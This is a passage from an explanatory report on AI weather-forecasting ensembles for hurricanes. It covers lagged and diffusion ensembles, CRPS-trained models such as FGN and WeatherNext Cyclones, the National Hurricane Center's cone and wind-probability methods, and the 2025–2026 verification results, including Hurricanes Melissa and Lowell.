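Subich and colleagues built their makeshift ensemble from GraphCast runs with different starting times, which makes it a lagged ensemble. The method requires no perturbations or extra networks. Brenowitz and colleagues had proposed it as a test for AI models, and they also used nine runs 12 hours apart, centred on the nominal starting time. A "five-day" ensemble therefore contains forecasts made three to seven days ahead.

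Four of the nine runs start after the nominal time, from weather that had not yet happened, so the method works only for tests on past weather. A real-time version would have to replace those four with older runs. With nine runs, the oldest member of a 36-hour forecast would be 132 hours old.

Testing models with lagged ensembles treats them all alike and requires no tuning. GraphCast's single forecasts had clearly lower errors than Pangu-Weather's, but the two models' lagged ensembles scored almost the same, and Pangu-Weather's was slightly better at many lead times for the height of the 500 hPa surface.

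To test whether GraphCast's training on longer forecasts was the cause, Brenowitz and colleagues trained versions of one network on forecasts one to eleven six-hour steps long. Longer training greatly reduced the error of single forecasts but improved the ensemble's CRPS much less, because the spread collapsed. The networks that rank best on single-forecast error can therefore be the worst starting point for an ensemble. A finer internal grid increased the spread. Mahesh and colleagues used both findings, and chose the largest of three network sizes partly because its lagged ensemble had the most realistic spread.

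### Fitting a distribution to past errors

Statistical post-processing uses a record of a model's past forecasts and the weather that followed, without changing the model itself. Bülte and colleagues built a record covering 2018 to 2021 for Pangu-Weather and used it to turn the model's single forecasts for 2022 into probabilities in two ways.

Isotonic distributional regression, the method later used in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons*, works separately at each grid point and lead time. It assumes only that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of exceeding any given value, and it finds the distributions that best fit past outcomes under that assumption. The alternative is a small neural network that predicts the centre and width of a bell curve, and can also use the location and Pangu-Weather's forecasts of other variables.

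The table gives the CRPS for east–west surface wind, in metres per second. The perturbed ensemble is the one that used differences between past maps.

| Lead time | European Centre's ensemble | Pangu-Weather, perturbed | Pangu-Weather, isotonic regression | Pangu-Weather, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 48 hours | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 48 to 120 hours | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
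| 120 hours or more | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

For the first two days, post-processing a single blurred forecast gave slightly better probabilities than 50 runs of the European Centre's physics-based model. It also gave the best calibration of all the methods applied to Pangu-Weather. The physics-based ensemble did better at longer lead times. The comparison favours Pangu-Weather, because the researchers treated ERA5 as the truth and did not post-process the European Centre's ensemble, although doing so would probably have improved it too.

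Both of Bülte's methods have trouble with hurricanes. Isotonic regression can assign a probability only to values that occurred in its record. If the strongest wind at a town in those four years was 50 knots, the method gives a zero chance of 64 knots, whatever the forecast. A bell curve allows for stronger winds, but their probability then depends on the curve's shape, not on any observed hurricane. If the record consists of ERA5 winds, the probabilities will at best be calibrated for ERA5's hurricanes, which are too weak.

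Separate distributions for each place also can't show that the two-town storm will hit only one of the towns. Bülte and colleagues describe ensemble copula coupling, which uses a physics-based ensemble to estimate how winds at different places vary together. It draws a set of winds from each town's distribution and assigns them to members so that they rank in the same order as the winds in the physics-based ensemble. If the members with a strong wind at A have a weak one at B, the corrected members will too. This requires an ensemble from another model. Another version takes the order from past observations, which assumes that the winds at the two towns are related in the present storm as they were in past weather.

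### How the hurricane cone and wind probabilities are made

The best-known picture of hurricane uncertainty in the United States is the forecast cone, a white area that widens along the predicted track. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters draw a circle around each forecast position of the storm's centre and then outline the whole set. Each circle is sized to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 49 nautical miles at 36 hours, 62 at 48 hours and 200 at five days.

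These radii are the same for every Atlantic storm in a season, so the width of the cone does not reflect how predictable the current storm is. The centre should fall outside the circle for a given hour about one time in three. An error only slightly larger than the 48-hour radius would equal the distance from Ian's landfall to the mouth of Tampa Bay. Dangerous wind and water can also reach far beyond the cone, which shows only where the centre may go.

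In 2026 the Center tried out a second cone alongside the usual one. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-22* (2026) explains that the new cone uses ellipses instead of circles, which separate errors in the storm's speed from errors to the left or right of the track. Each ellipse should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. The new cone shows the shape of the usual error better, but it is still based on errors from the last five years.

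The wind-speed probabilities, such as the 14% for Fort Myers on the Monday before Ian, are closer to what officials need to know. *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities*, from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, describes how they are calculated. A computer adds errors drawn at random from the past five years to the official track, both along it and across it. It keeps successive errors correlated, because a storm that is well to the right of its forecast track after 24 hours will probably still be to the right after 36. It varies the storm's intensity in a similar way, and its size according to how much cyclones normally vary in size.

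After repeating this 1,000 times, the program counts how many simulated storms bring winds of at least 34, 50 or 64 knots to each place. A 14% chance of hurricane-force wind in Fort Myers means about 140 of the 1,000 storms produced it there. The simulation is necessary because storms weaken over land, so the error in intensity depends on the track, and no simple formula describes the two errors together.

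Storm surge forecasts use the same principle. The National Hurricane Center starts from its official forecast and uses the errors in its past forecasts to create a set of storms with different landfall points, speeds, intensities and sizes, then computes the flooding from each. Its public map shows the water level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded at each location. An official can compare that level with an evacuation trigger such as Lee County's reported 10% chance of six feet.

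These methods move a whole storm at a time, whereas post-processing adjusts each grid point on its own. Each of the 1,000 simulations shows which towns are hit together, even though the published probabilities list each town separately. An emergency manager could use the individual simulations to find out whether two counties will compete for the same shelters.

### What an error record can do for a smooth model

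The central track in these calculations doesn't have to come from a physics-based model. Blurring does little harm to track forecasts, so forecasters could measure the track errors of a blurred but accurate AI model over several seasons and add those errors to its next forecast. If future errors resemble past ones, the resulting track probabilities will be calibrated. An AI model can also rerun several past seasons quickly, so forecasters don't have to wait years to measure a new version's errors. The reruns must use storms from outside the training data, or the errors will look too small.

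A forecast that is calibrated over many storms can still give the wrong odds for the present one. Suppose a circle is meant to contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. If half of all storms are easy to forecast and half are hard, a circle that contains the centre in 85% of the easy cases and 48% of the hard ones meets that target overall. But officials who trust the two-thirds figure will underestimate the chance of a landfall outside the circle when the storm is hard to forecast, and may evacuate people who are in little danger when it is easy.

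Forecasters can reduce this problem by sorting past errors according to how uncertain the situation was. *Tropical cyclone wind speed probabilities*, a conference abstract, describes a version that divides official track errors into three groups, using a measure that tends to rise when forecast models disagree. The program draws errors from the group that matches the present storm. Errors varied much more in the group with the highest values. The measure requires several forecasts to compare, so it could not be calculated from a single smooth forecast.

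Sorting still can't recover every kind of uncertainty. When the steering currents divide and could carry a storm to either town A or town B, a model that minimises squared error at that lead time may put the track midway between them. Adding errors from ordinary storms would then spread the probability around that midpoint, giving the highest chance of a strike where the storm is least likely to go. An ensemble whose members follow both branches would show both possible tracks.

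Moving a blurred storm to 1,000 positions also leaves it blurred in each one. The official program avoids this by adding errors to the Center's intensity forecast instead of using the winds on a model's map. A blurred AI model would need its winds from another source too, such as a correction fitted to observed cyclones.

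## Tests on past weather: models trained to produce ensembles

A network can also generate the range of outcomes itself. It takes random numbers as an extra input, so each new draw gives a different forecast from the same starting state. Brolly proved that training on the squared error of a single forecast leads a network to ignore those numbers, so developers have to train it differently. The two main methods are diffusion and training on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

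### Diffusion: squared error without the blur

GenCast, the Google DeepMind ensemble whose cyclone winds are too low, is a diffusion model. Its developers trained it by adding random noise of a known size to the real weather map for the next time step, then having the network recover the clean map from the noisy one and the two previous weather maps. The loss was a weighted squared error, so the prediction that minimized it was still an average.

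The model now averages over a different set of outcomes. Suppose again that town A will get either 100 or 20 knots, with equal odds, and that the noisy map shows 80 knots there. For each of three amounts of noise, the table gives the estimate with the lowest expected squared error.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the real wind is 100 knots | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 knots | 50% | 60 knots |
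| 40 knots | 73% | 78 knots |
| 20 knots | 98% | 99 knots |

When the noise is heavy, a reading of 80 barely makes one outcome more likely than the other, so the best estimate is still the blurred one. The same reading almost rules out 20 knots when the noise is light.

GenCast makes a forecast by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. The first estimates are blurred, but the remaining noise happens to make one town more likely, and each pass makes the estimate more definite until the map shows a full-strength storm at town A or town B. A different random start may put the storm at the other town. Squared error causes blur only when the network must give a single answer while its input still allows several outcomes.

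The finished map becomes the input for the next 12-hour step. In the earlier example, where the steering currents divide, the storm would therefore go to A in some members and to B in others.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) compared GenCast with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on 1,320 targets and found it more skilful on 97.4% of them. A later version, fine-tuned on operational analyses, kept most of that lead in tests on 2023 weather. Its CRPS was 5.6% better on average until late June, when the European Centre halved the grid spacing of its ensemble, and 3.7% better afterwards.

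Diffusion makes GenCast slow because each 12-hour step takes about 40 passes through the network. For new projects, Google now recommends a faster design trained on the CRPS.

### Scoring two members together

To calculate the CRPS, write F(z) for the forecast probability that the wind will be z or less, and y for the wind that occurred. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the squared gap between the forecast probabilities and those of a perfect forecast. For a single forecast without any spread, it equals the absolute error.

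An ensemble has only a limited number of members, N, so developers estimate the score from them. If the members x₁ to x_N are independent, an unbiased estimate is the fair CRPS:

fair CRPS = (1/N) × Σ |xₙ − y| − 1/(2N(N − 1)) × Σ |xₙ − xₘ|.

The first sum runs over the members and measures accuracy. The second runs over all ordered pairs of members and measures spread, which lowers the score. With two members, the formula reduces to

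(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2.

Suppose town A gets 100 knots. If two members both forecast the blurred 60 knots, each is off by 40 and there is no spread between them, so they score 40. They would also score 40 if the town got 20 knots.

If each member instead forecasts 100 or 20 knots at random, with equal odds, both are right a quarter of the time, and the pair scores 0. Both are wrong another quarter of the time, and the pair scores 80. They disagree the other half of the time, when the average miss is 40 and subtracting the spread term, also 40, gives a score of 0. The overall average is 20, half the score of the blurred pair.

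A network can't guarantee a perfect score of 0 by always splitting the pair, with one member at 100 knots and the other at 20, because it computes each member from separate random numbers without access to the other. Over many cases, the average score is lowest when the members show each outcome as often as it happens. The next table assumes that the town has a 20% chance of 100 knots and an 80% chance of 20 knots.

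| What each member shows | Average miss | Spread term | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 knots | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Always the mean, 36 knots | 25.6 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 100 knots one time in five | 25.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 100 knots half the time | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

If developers scored only the average miss, a model would score best by forecasting 20 knots every time and never a hurricane. With the spread term included, it scores best by giving the hurricane its actual 20% chance.

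Alet, Price and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN) with this loss in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). The European Centre trained the ensemble version of its AIFS with a related loss.

### Thirty-two random numbers and four networks

For each member, FGN draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve at every six-hour step. The numbers are fed into layers throughout the network that rescale its internal signals in the same way everywhere on the globe, so each draw in effect makes a slightly different network. A single pass through the network then produces the next weather map of about 87 million values.

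The European Centre's model also feeds random numbers into such layers, but uses separate values for each location. Alet and colleagues (2025) argue that this adds fine-scale noise. FGN uses the same 32 numbers at every location, so it cannot add independent noise at neighbouring points.

The developers trained four networks from different random initial weights, much as Mahesh and colleagues did with 29. Each ensemble member uses one network for its whole forecast. The 32 numbers represent randomness in the weather that the grid can't capture, and the differences between networks represent uncertainty about the model itself.

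Neither represents uncertainty about the starting state. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published for the later cyclone version of the model, the authors concede to the referees that they do not sample errors in the starting analysis. The network can still learn the typical effect of such errors, because its training data contain them. But it has no direct way to widen the spread when a particular analysis is unusually poor, as it may be before reconnaissance aircraft reach a storm.

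Training used two members per example, the minimum for the fair CRPS. The authors told the referees that using more members would make each estimate of the loss less noisy but leave computing time to train on fewer weather situations.

The researchers trained FGN first on single six-hour steps and then on forecasts of up to eight steps, or two days. Training on longer forecasts makes a model blur when the loss is squared error, but it helped here because the loss was the CRPS. A reduced FGN, with one network of GenCast's size, beat GenCast's CRPS by 2.7% on average after single-step training and by 4% after the longer training. The single-step version also broke down into unphysical weather in roughly one in a thousand 15-day forecasts, a fault the researchers did not find after the longer training.

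### Learning from cyclone records

WeatherNext Cyclones is an FGN with extra outputs for tropical cyclones. Its live version is FNV3, discussed earlier. Its developers turned the IBTrACS archive of nearly 5,000 storms into maps that the network could learn to predict alongside the weather.

One map has a smooth peak at each storm's centre, and the network learns to predict it as the probability that a cyclone is there. Other maps hold the storm's maximum wind, its central pressure and its wind radii, which are the distances that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach in each of four quadrants. These maps have values only near a cyclone, so the network in effect learns how strong and large a cyclone would be if its centre were at a given point. A tracking program follows the peak from step to step and reads off the values.

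The cyclone outputs do not feed into the next step, so one referee asked why the developers hadn't trained a separate cyclone model on finished weather forecasts. They answered that 5,000 storms is a small training set, and that a shared network can apply what it learns from the far more plentiful weather data to cyclones. Their test modestly supports this argument. When Alet and colleagues located storms on the weather maps alone, the version also trained on cyclone records had slightly smaller track errors from just after day five, but no real advantage in intensity. The intensity gain mentioned earlier came from the cyclone outputs.

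According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the system produced 50 members at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Each 15-day member takes about a minute on one specialised chip, and 256 chips can finish 1,000 members in about 20 minutes. The larger ensemble matters for unlikely disasters, because an outcome with a 1% chance will be absent from about 60% of 50-member ensembles but almost never from one with 1,000 members. Adding members does not remove faults common to all four networks.

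### Track, intensity and size in past seasons

Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 and 2024. For each year, they retrained the model on data ending the previous December, as they would have had to in real use.

When the European Centre's ensemble mean track was off by 300 km, the AI ensemble's mean track was about 100 km closer to the actual track. The AI ensemble's error did not reach 300 km until 27 hours later in the forecast. The European Centre's ensemble had taken about a decade to gain 22 hours of lead time. The AI model's average track error three days ahead was around 100 km.

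The researchers used HWRF, a US regional hurricane model with a long record, as the historical benchmark for intensity. WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 40 hours further ahead than HWRF before its average error reached 15 knots. It also beat HWRF's successor, HAFS, which has a grid spacing of 2 km around the storm, although HAFS was closer in a fair number of individual cases. For wind radii, WeatherNext Cyclones had smaller errors than both the global and the regional physics-based models in nearly all the comparisons.

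Several choices in the test affect these margins:

- The AI forecast was an ensemble mean, which has an advantage over the single runs of HWRF and HAFS because averaging cancels some errors.
- The researchers treated the European Centre's ensemble as available after six hours, although forecasters usually wait about 12, so the practical gain over it is larger than the published one.
- The averages include only storms that every model in the comparison had forecast. A referee objected that this flatters a cautious model that misses many storms. The authors replied that their tests of strike probabilities count the misses.

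The model's intensity errors were larger for stronger storms. The *Peer Review File* reports correlations of about 0.38 to 0.50 between the size of the error and the storm's actual strength, at lead times of one to seven days. The model's advantage over HAFS did not depend on storm strength. For a major hurricane, officials can expect the model's error to be smaller than that of HAFS but larger than the model's overall average.

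The archive for 2025 was still provisional, so the researchers checked only average errors, and only in the North Atlantic and East Pacific. That test revealed blurring caused by the tracking program rather than the network. The program's first version averaged the predicted values around a storm's centre, which smoothed the wind radii. A new version, introduced in late September 2025, read the values at the centre, and the wind radii became much more accurate.

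### Accurate winds from a 28 km grid

These intensity results are surprising because forecasters had assumed that a good intensity forecast requires a grid fine enough to simulate the ring of violent wind around the eye. The model's grid, at about 28 km, is too coarse for that. A smaller version of the model, on a 111 km grid, did worse than the full one but still beat most earlier models. Google DeepMind says it "remains an open research question" how its models forecast intensity well on such coarse grids.

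The model does not simulate the ring. After a referee objected to wording that implied it did, the paper was revised to say that the model infers a cyclone's properties from the larger-scale weather. The surrounding temperature, humidity and winds evidently contain enough information to estimate the maximum wind, at least for storms like those in the archive.

A physics-based model uses the same equations for an unprecedented hurricane as for an ordinary one. A relationship that a network has learned from past weather is less certain to hold for such a storm, and the experiment that withheld strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data showed how badly a network can fail when it has to extrapolate. The published tests include no similar experiment on WeatherNext Cyclones, so its good average over two seasons is little evidence of how well it would forecast a storm stronger than any on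 record.

### How far the probabilities can be trusted

For everyday weather, the ensembles have about the right spread. Alet and colleagues (2025) found that FGN's spread/skill ratio stayed very close to 1 for surface and upper-air variables at all lead times up to 15 days. GenCast's ratio was slightly worse over the first five to seven days. The GenCast version fine-tuned for operational use was also slightly less well calibrated than the original, which was trained and scored on ERA5.

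The first draft of the WeatherNext Cyclones study described its calibration for cyclone tracks as similar to that of the European Centre's ensemble, according to a referee who asked for clarification. A similar ratio of spread to error is an improvement if the error is smaller, because the ensemble members lie closer together and the smaller error justifies their smaller spread. This would let officials evacuate less of the coast at the same level of risk.

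The researchers calculated the track ratio using only the members that still contained a cyclone, and only when at least 30% of members did. The ratio can therefore look good even when the storm wrongly dies out in many members. Strike probabilities are a stricter test because a member without a storm counts as no strike at every location.

Alet and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for the chance that winds of 34, 50 or 64 knots would reach each place, either at a particular moment or at any time up to that moment. The arrival of 34-knot winds sets the deadline for an evacuation. They concluded that their model's wind probabilities were more reliable than those of the European Centre's ensemble, and that its track probabilities were more reliable than those of both that ensemble and GenCast.

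"More reliable" is a comparison, and it leaves several gaps for an official:

- The diagrams cover lead times of three, five, seven and ten days. They have no separate result for 36 hours, when Lee County would have had to decide about its lowest zone.
- They group probabilities into bands ten percentage points wide. A county that acts at 10%, as Lee County's plan reportedly specified, has its threshold on the edge between two bands, and the lowest band mixes chances of 1% with chances of 9%.
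- The comparison leaves out the National Hurricane Center's own wind-speed probabilities, which are the ones American officials use.
- The "observed" winds are areas drawn from the recorded wind radii. A radius is the farthest that such winds reach in a quadrant, so some places inside the area had weaker winds.

The results also pool storms from around the world, so errors in one ocean can offset errors in another. Two seasons contain few landfalls on any one coast.

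Rapid intensification is the harder test, since most models in TCBench showed little or no skill at predicting it. Its forecast probability is the share of ensemble members that predict it. An official or forecaster can turn that probability into a yes-or-no warning by choosing a threshold. A lower threshold catches more events but also causes more false alarms. In the Atlantic and East Pacific, WeatherNext Cyclones often had fewer false alarms than the leading physics-based models when both caught the same share of events.

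This test followed the Center's practice of looking only at the first 24 hours of each forecast. It therefore did not cover strengthening between 24 and 48 hours ahead, which is more dangerous for a county with a long clearance time.

The members of the small 111 km version spread too widely at short lead times, and Alet and colleagues blame this for its less reliable probabilities of rapid intensification. If the members' winds vary too much, some will rise by 30 knots by chance alone, which would tend to make the stated probability too high.

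Most of this evidence comes from the developers, although their co-authors include forecasters from the National Hurricane Center and the UK Met Office. Chalumeau and colleagues, who are not among the developers, found FGN's peak winds too weak, but they measured the winds on its weather maps. FGN's separate cyclone outputs are designed to avoid that weakness. One referee also checked the live forecasts independently and reported that they gave better probabilities of intensity and rapid intensification than existing models.

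### Whether the members form coherent storms

The CRPS loss scores each place separately, so a model can give accurate probabilities at every place and still produce unrealistic storms. Suppose a hurricane with 100-knot winds always hits exactly one of two towns, and each is equally likely to be hit. An ensemble can correctly give each town a 50% chance of those winds, but if the winds are drawn independently for each town, a quarter of the members will show a hurricane in both towns and another quarter will show one in neither.

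A referee reviewing WeatherNext Cyclones wrote that an ensemble could be well calibrated point by point and still have incoherent patterns of uncertainty.

Researchers can detect the fault by pooling, or scoring a summary of several places instead of each place alone. In the example, the stronger of the two winds is always 100 knots. In the incoherent ensemble, the maximum is 100 knots in three-quarters of the members and 20 in the rest. Subtracting the spread term of 15 knots from the average miss of 20 gives a CRPS of 5. An ensemble whose members each put the storm in exactly one town scores 0. Scoring the average wind of the two towns gives the same two scores.

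In 2025, Alet and colleagues pooled FGN's forecasts over areas from 120 km to 3,828 km across and compared them with GenCast's. GenCast is a demanding comparison because its training covers the whole map together.

| What the researchers scored | FGN's average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Each place separately | 6.5% |
| Average over an area | 8.7% |
| Maximum over an area | 7.5% |
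| Surface wind speed, from its two components | 4.8% |

Pooling slightly increased FGN's advantage, which should have shrunk or vanished if FGN had good odds at each place but incoherent maps. The wind speed result similarly tests whether the eastward and northward winds fit together, since the loss had scored them separately. The reduced version, with one network of GenCast's size and single-step training, also beat GenCast on most pooled scores, so FGN's coherence doesn't depend on its greater size.

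The researchers speculate that the 32 random numbers explain this. With so few numbers controlling 87 million values, the network can't adjust each place independently. The easiest way to get the odds right everywhere may be to learn which changes occur together, but there is no guarantee that the network will do so.

The power spectra support the pooled scores. FGN's maps of temperature and humidity kept a realistic amount of detail out to 15 days, with no sign of the blur that training on squared error produces. Smooth fields such as the height of pressure surfaces had some excess energy at wavelengths near 100 km, and some humidity maps had faint honeycomb patterns from the network's internal mesh. The developers suspect that 32 numbers may be slightly too few and may force neighbouring points to vary together when they shouldn't. They also discarded and retrained one of the four networks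 after its spectra showed that its forecasts were unstable.

Hurricanes cover so little of the globe that they hardly affect either test. Running a conventional tracking program on the weather maps of WeatherNext Cyclones gives better evidence about them. The program searches for a centre of low pressure with warm air above it, and can follow a storm only if both persist from one map to the next. The *Peer Review File* reports that the program's track errors were close to those from the model's own cyclone outputs, which would be unlikely if members contained scattered fragments of storms.

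A cyclone's predicted strength and size could also jump from one time step to the next, because the network predicts them without using the values it gave six hours earlier. The first tracking program's output did sometimes jump, and the September 2025 version includes a step to prevent this. The authors argue that any remaining jumps in wind speed would have caused many false alarms of rapid intensification, and they did not see many.

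The cyclone outputs offer a further safeguard for evacuation decisions because each member describes a storm by one centre and a set of wind radii, so its winds cover a single connected area. An emergency manager could use the members to see which counties are likely to be hit together, as with the National Hurricane Center's 1,000 simulated storms. The outputs do not include water levels, so a surge model would have to calculate the flooding for each member. Surge depends partly on the distance from the centre to the strongest winds. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts that distance, but the main evaluation omits it because the archive has too few reliable measurements to test it.

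## The real-time record in the 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

A live forecast is recorded before anyone knows what the storm will do, whereas researchers testing a model on past storms already know the outcomes when they choose which storms to include and how to score the forecasts. WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's ensemble trained partly on cyclone records, went live in 2025, the first season that the National Hurricane Center used AI weather models in its real-time work.

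There were hundreds of forecasts during the two seasons but very few evacuations in the United States. Reinhart notes in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that no hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, for the first time in ten years. In 2026 the Atlantic had only one hurricane, Isaias.

### Track errors in 2025

The Center's scores are the best evidence for 2025. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared each forecast with the storm's path and strength as analysts reconstructed them after the season. They scored each model in the form forecasters could have used at the time. A new run of the GFS, the main US physics-based model, finishes about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so forecasters shift the previous run to match the storm's latest position and strength, and the Center scores that version.

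Google's entry was its ensemble mean. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. Within each ocean, the averages for both forecasts cover the same cases.

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, Google | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 hours | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
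| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

From 24 to 72 hours, the errors in Google's mean forecast were 15 to 18% smaller than those in the official Atlantic forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues understate this gain when they describe Google's mean as slightly better from 12 to 72 hours. At 36 hours, though, the gain was only 7 nautical miles, about a tenth of the distance from Hurricane Ian's landfall to the mouth of Tampa Bay, so it would seldom decide which county has to evacuate.

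In the eastern Pacific, Google's lead was clearest from 48 to 120 hours. The official forecasts there set accuracy records at most lead times, but Google's errors at four days were 27% smaller. That figure comes from 66 forecasts, many of them successive forecasts of the same few storms. The comparison leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five eastern Pacific storms because Google's model was not yet available.

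These scores show that blending Google's forecast with other guidance usually made the Atlantic track forecast a little worse over the first three days. They don't measure how well people forecast without AI, because forecasters could consult Google's output while they wrote the official forecast.

### Intensity, and what the press made of it

The Center judges intensity forecasts by their skill, which is the percentage by which they improve on a simple baseline:

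skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms, and weakens the storm over land. A forecast with negative skill has larger errors than this baseline, which has no model of the present atmosphere. The next table gives average errors, in knots, in maximum wind for the Atlantic in 2025.

| Lead time | Official | Google | European Centre, physics-based | Baseline |
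|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 36 hours | 11.7 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 18.9 |
| 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 96 hours | 17.2 | 17.3 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

At 48 hours, Google's skill was 46%, compared with 43% for the official forecast and −6% for the European Centre. Google and the official forecast were close at most lead times. Google had the smaller error at 36, 48 and 60 hours, the two tied at 72, and the official forecast had the smaller error at the other four. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight lead times.

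Press accounts made stronger claims. In Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, Michael Lowry, the Miami station's hurricane specialist, wrote that Google's model beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times. The National Hurricane Center's final figures for the Atlantic show it ahead at three of eight lead times. The figures do support Lowry's similar claim about track forecasts.

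The Center's side has also overstated its case. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said verification over many storms showed that the official forecast was more accurate than any individual model. That fairly describes the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, in a comparison that excluded Google's model, but not track forecasts in 2025.

Hurricane strength was unusually hard to predict that year. Three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5, and rapid intensification made up about 10% of all cases. In official forecasts made 60 hours or more ahead, intensity errors were more than 40% above their average for the previous five years.

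For storms from 2023 to 2025 that intensified rapidly, official forecasts still predicted a larger share of the rapid intensification events than any of the real-time models compared. They also had a higher critical success index, which counts false alarms as well as misses. Cangialosi and colleagues do not name Google's model in this comparison, and it ran live in only one of the three years, so the result doesn't show whether forecasters predict rapid intensification better than Google's ensemble.

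### The European Centre's two models

Over the season, the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, had smaller track errors than the official forecast but no skill in predicting intensity, according to scores that Local 10 published for the Atlantic and Pacific combined. Lowry blames the lack of intensity skill on coarse training data and a training method that minimises error, two of the causes that researchers have found in tests on past storms.

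The Centre's physics-based model did little better on intensity. In the Atlantic, it was worse than the baseline up to 60 hours ahead and only slightly better afterwards. In the eastern Pacific, it was worse at every lead time. An official who switched from it to AIFS would therefore have had more accurate track forecasts and lost almost nothing on intensity, because neither model's winds were usable without correction.

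The European Centre's August 2026 correction applies to the single AIFS forecast. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, warned that the AIFS ensemble would keep underestimating hurricane strength for the rest of that season, so it would have understated the chance of hurricane-force wind.

### Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

The Center issued its first advisory on Tropical Storm Melissa on 21 October 2025. The currents steering the storm were weak, model forecasts differed widely, and forecasters could not tell how quickly it would develop. The GFS wrongly forecast that Melissa would turn away before reaching Jamaica, which raised the model's average Atlantic track error for the season by 20 to 30% at lead times of four to seven days.

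Reinhart, a senior specialist at the Center, said the track forecasts from Google's ensemble mean were as good as the official ones or slightly better, and much better than those from every other individual model. Hogsett recalled that the AI models settled very early on the likely track and strength.

The official forecast developed as follows:

- **23 October, five days before landfall.** Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds. The Center predicted a Category 4 hurricane of 125 knots over western Jamaica.
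- **24 October, four days before.** The Center predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and its position was off by only 11 nautical miles.
- **25 October, nearly three days before.** The Center predicted a Category 5 landfall.
- **28 October.** Melissa came ashore near New Hope, Jamaica, with winds of 160 knots, which ties the Atlantic record for a landfall.

The storm killed 45 people in Jamaica and 93 across the Caribbean.

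The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the model guidance up to four days ahead. This evidence comes from one storm, but it fits the finding from past seasons that Google's intensity errors grow with the strength of the storm. Forecasters improved on the models where an underestimate would have been most dangerous, although their own five-day forecast was 35 knots too low. Neither Reinhart nor Hogsett reports what chance of a Category 5 landfall the AI ensembles gave on any of these days, which a Jamaican official weighing an evacuation would have wanted to know.

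A few weeks earlier, Tropical Storm Imelda had posed the problem of dividing steering currents. The much stronger Hurricane Humberto was close by, and the long-range forecasts split into two groups. Early official forecasts brought Imelda closer to the southeastern United States than it actually came. For the first time, the Center sent an aircraft around both storms on the same flights to get more observations into the models. The official track errors for Imelda were among the year's largest. Cangialosi and colleagues give errors by storm for the official forecast but not for the models, so their figures don't show whether the AI ensembles handled the split any better.

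### A 2026 season with one Atlantic hurricane

NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific, including ten hurricanes, eight of them major. Almost all the season's evidence on AI forecasts of hurricanes therefore comes from the Pacific.

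The Center published its 2025 scores at the end of March, so final scores for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027. Until then, the best figures are preliminary ones from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Up to 6 September, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, Google's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the Center's, but both were less accurate than those from HCCA, a weighted blend of models that corrects each for its past errors. Google's track forecasts were still ahead in mid-October.

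Published accounts of AI failures are scarce. Hogsett said that traditional models did better than AI in some cases in 2025, without naming them. The clearest example of a weakness in 2026 is Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September. Google's forecasts for Lowell had a much smaller average track error than any others, but the early ones changed far more from run to run than the official forecasts did. In the last three days, the storm's predicted path shifted well to the east, which suddenly put the westernmost islands at risk of a direct hit.

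Average error doesn't show how much a model's forecasts shift from one run to the next. Suppose one model's forecasts alternate between 40 miles east and 40 miles west of the true track, while another's are always 50 miles east. The first model has the lower average error, but its forecast risk for a county near the edge of the danger area would rise and fall every six hours. The county can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts, partly because of large evacuations.

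### Hurricane Isaias, October 2026
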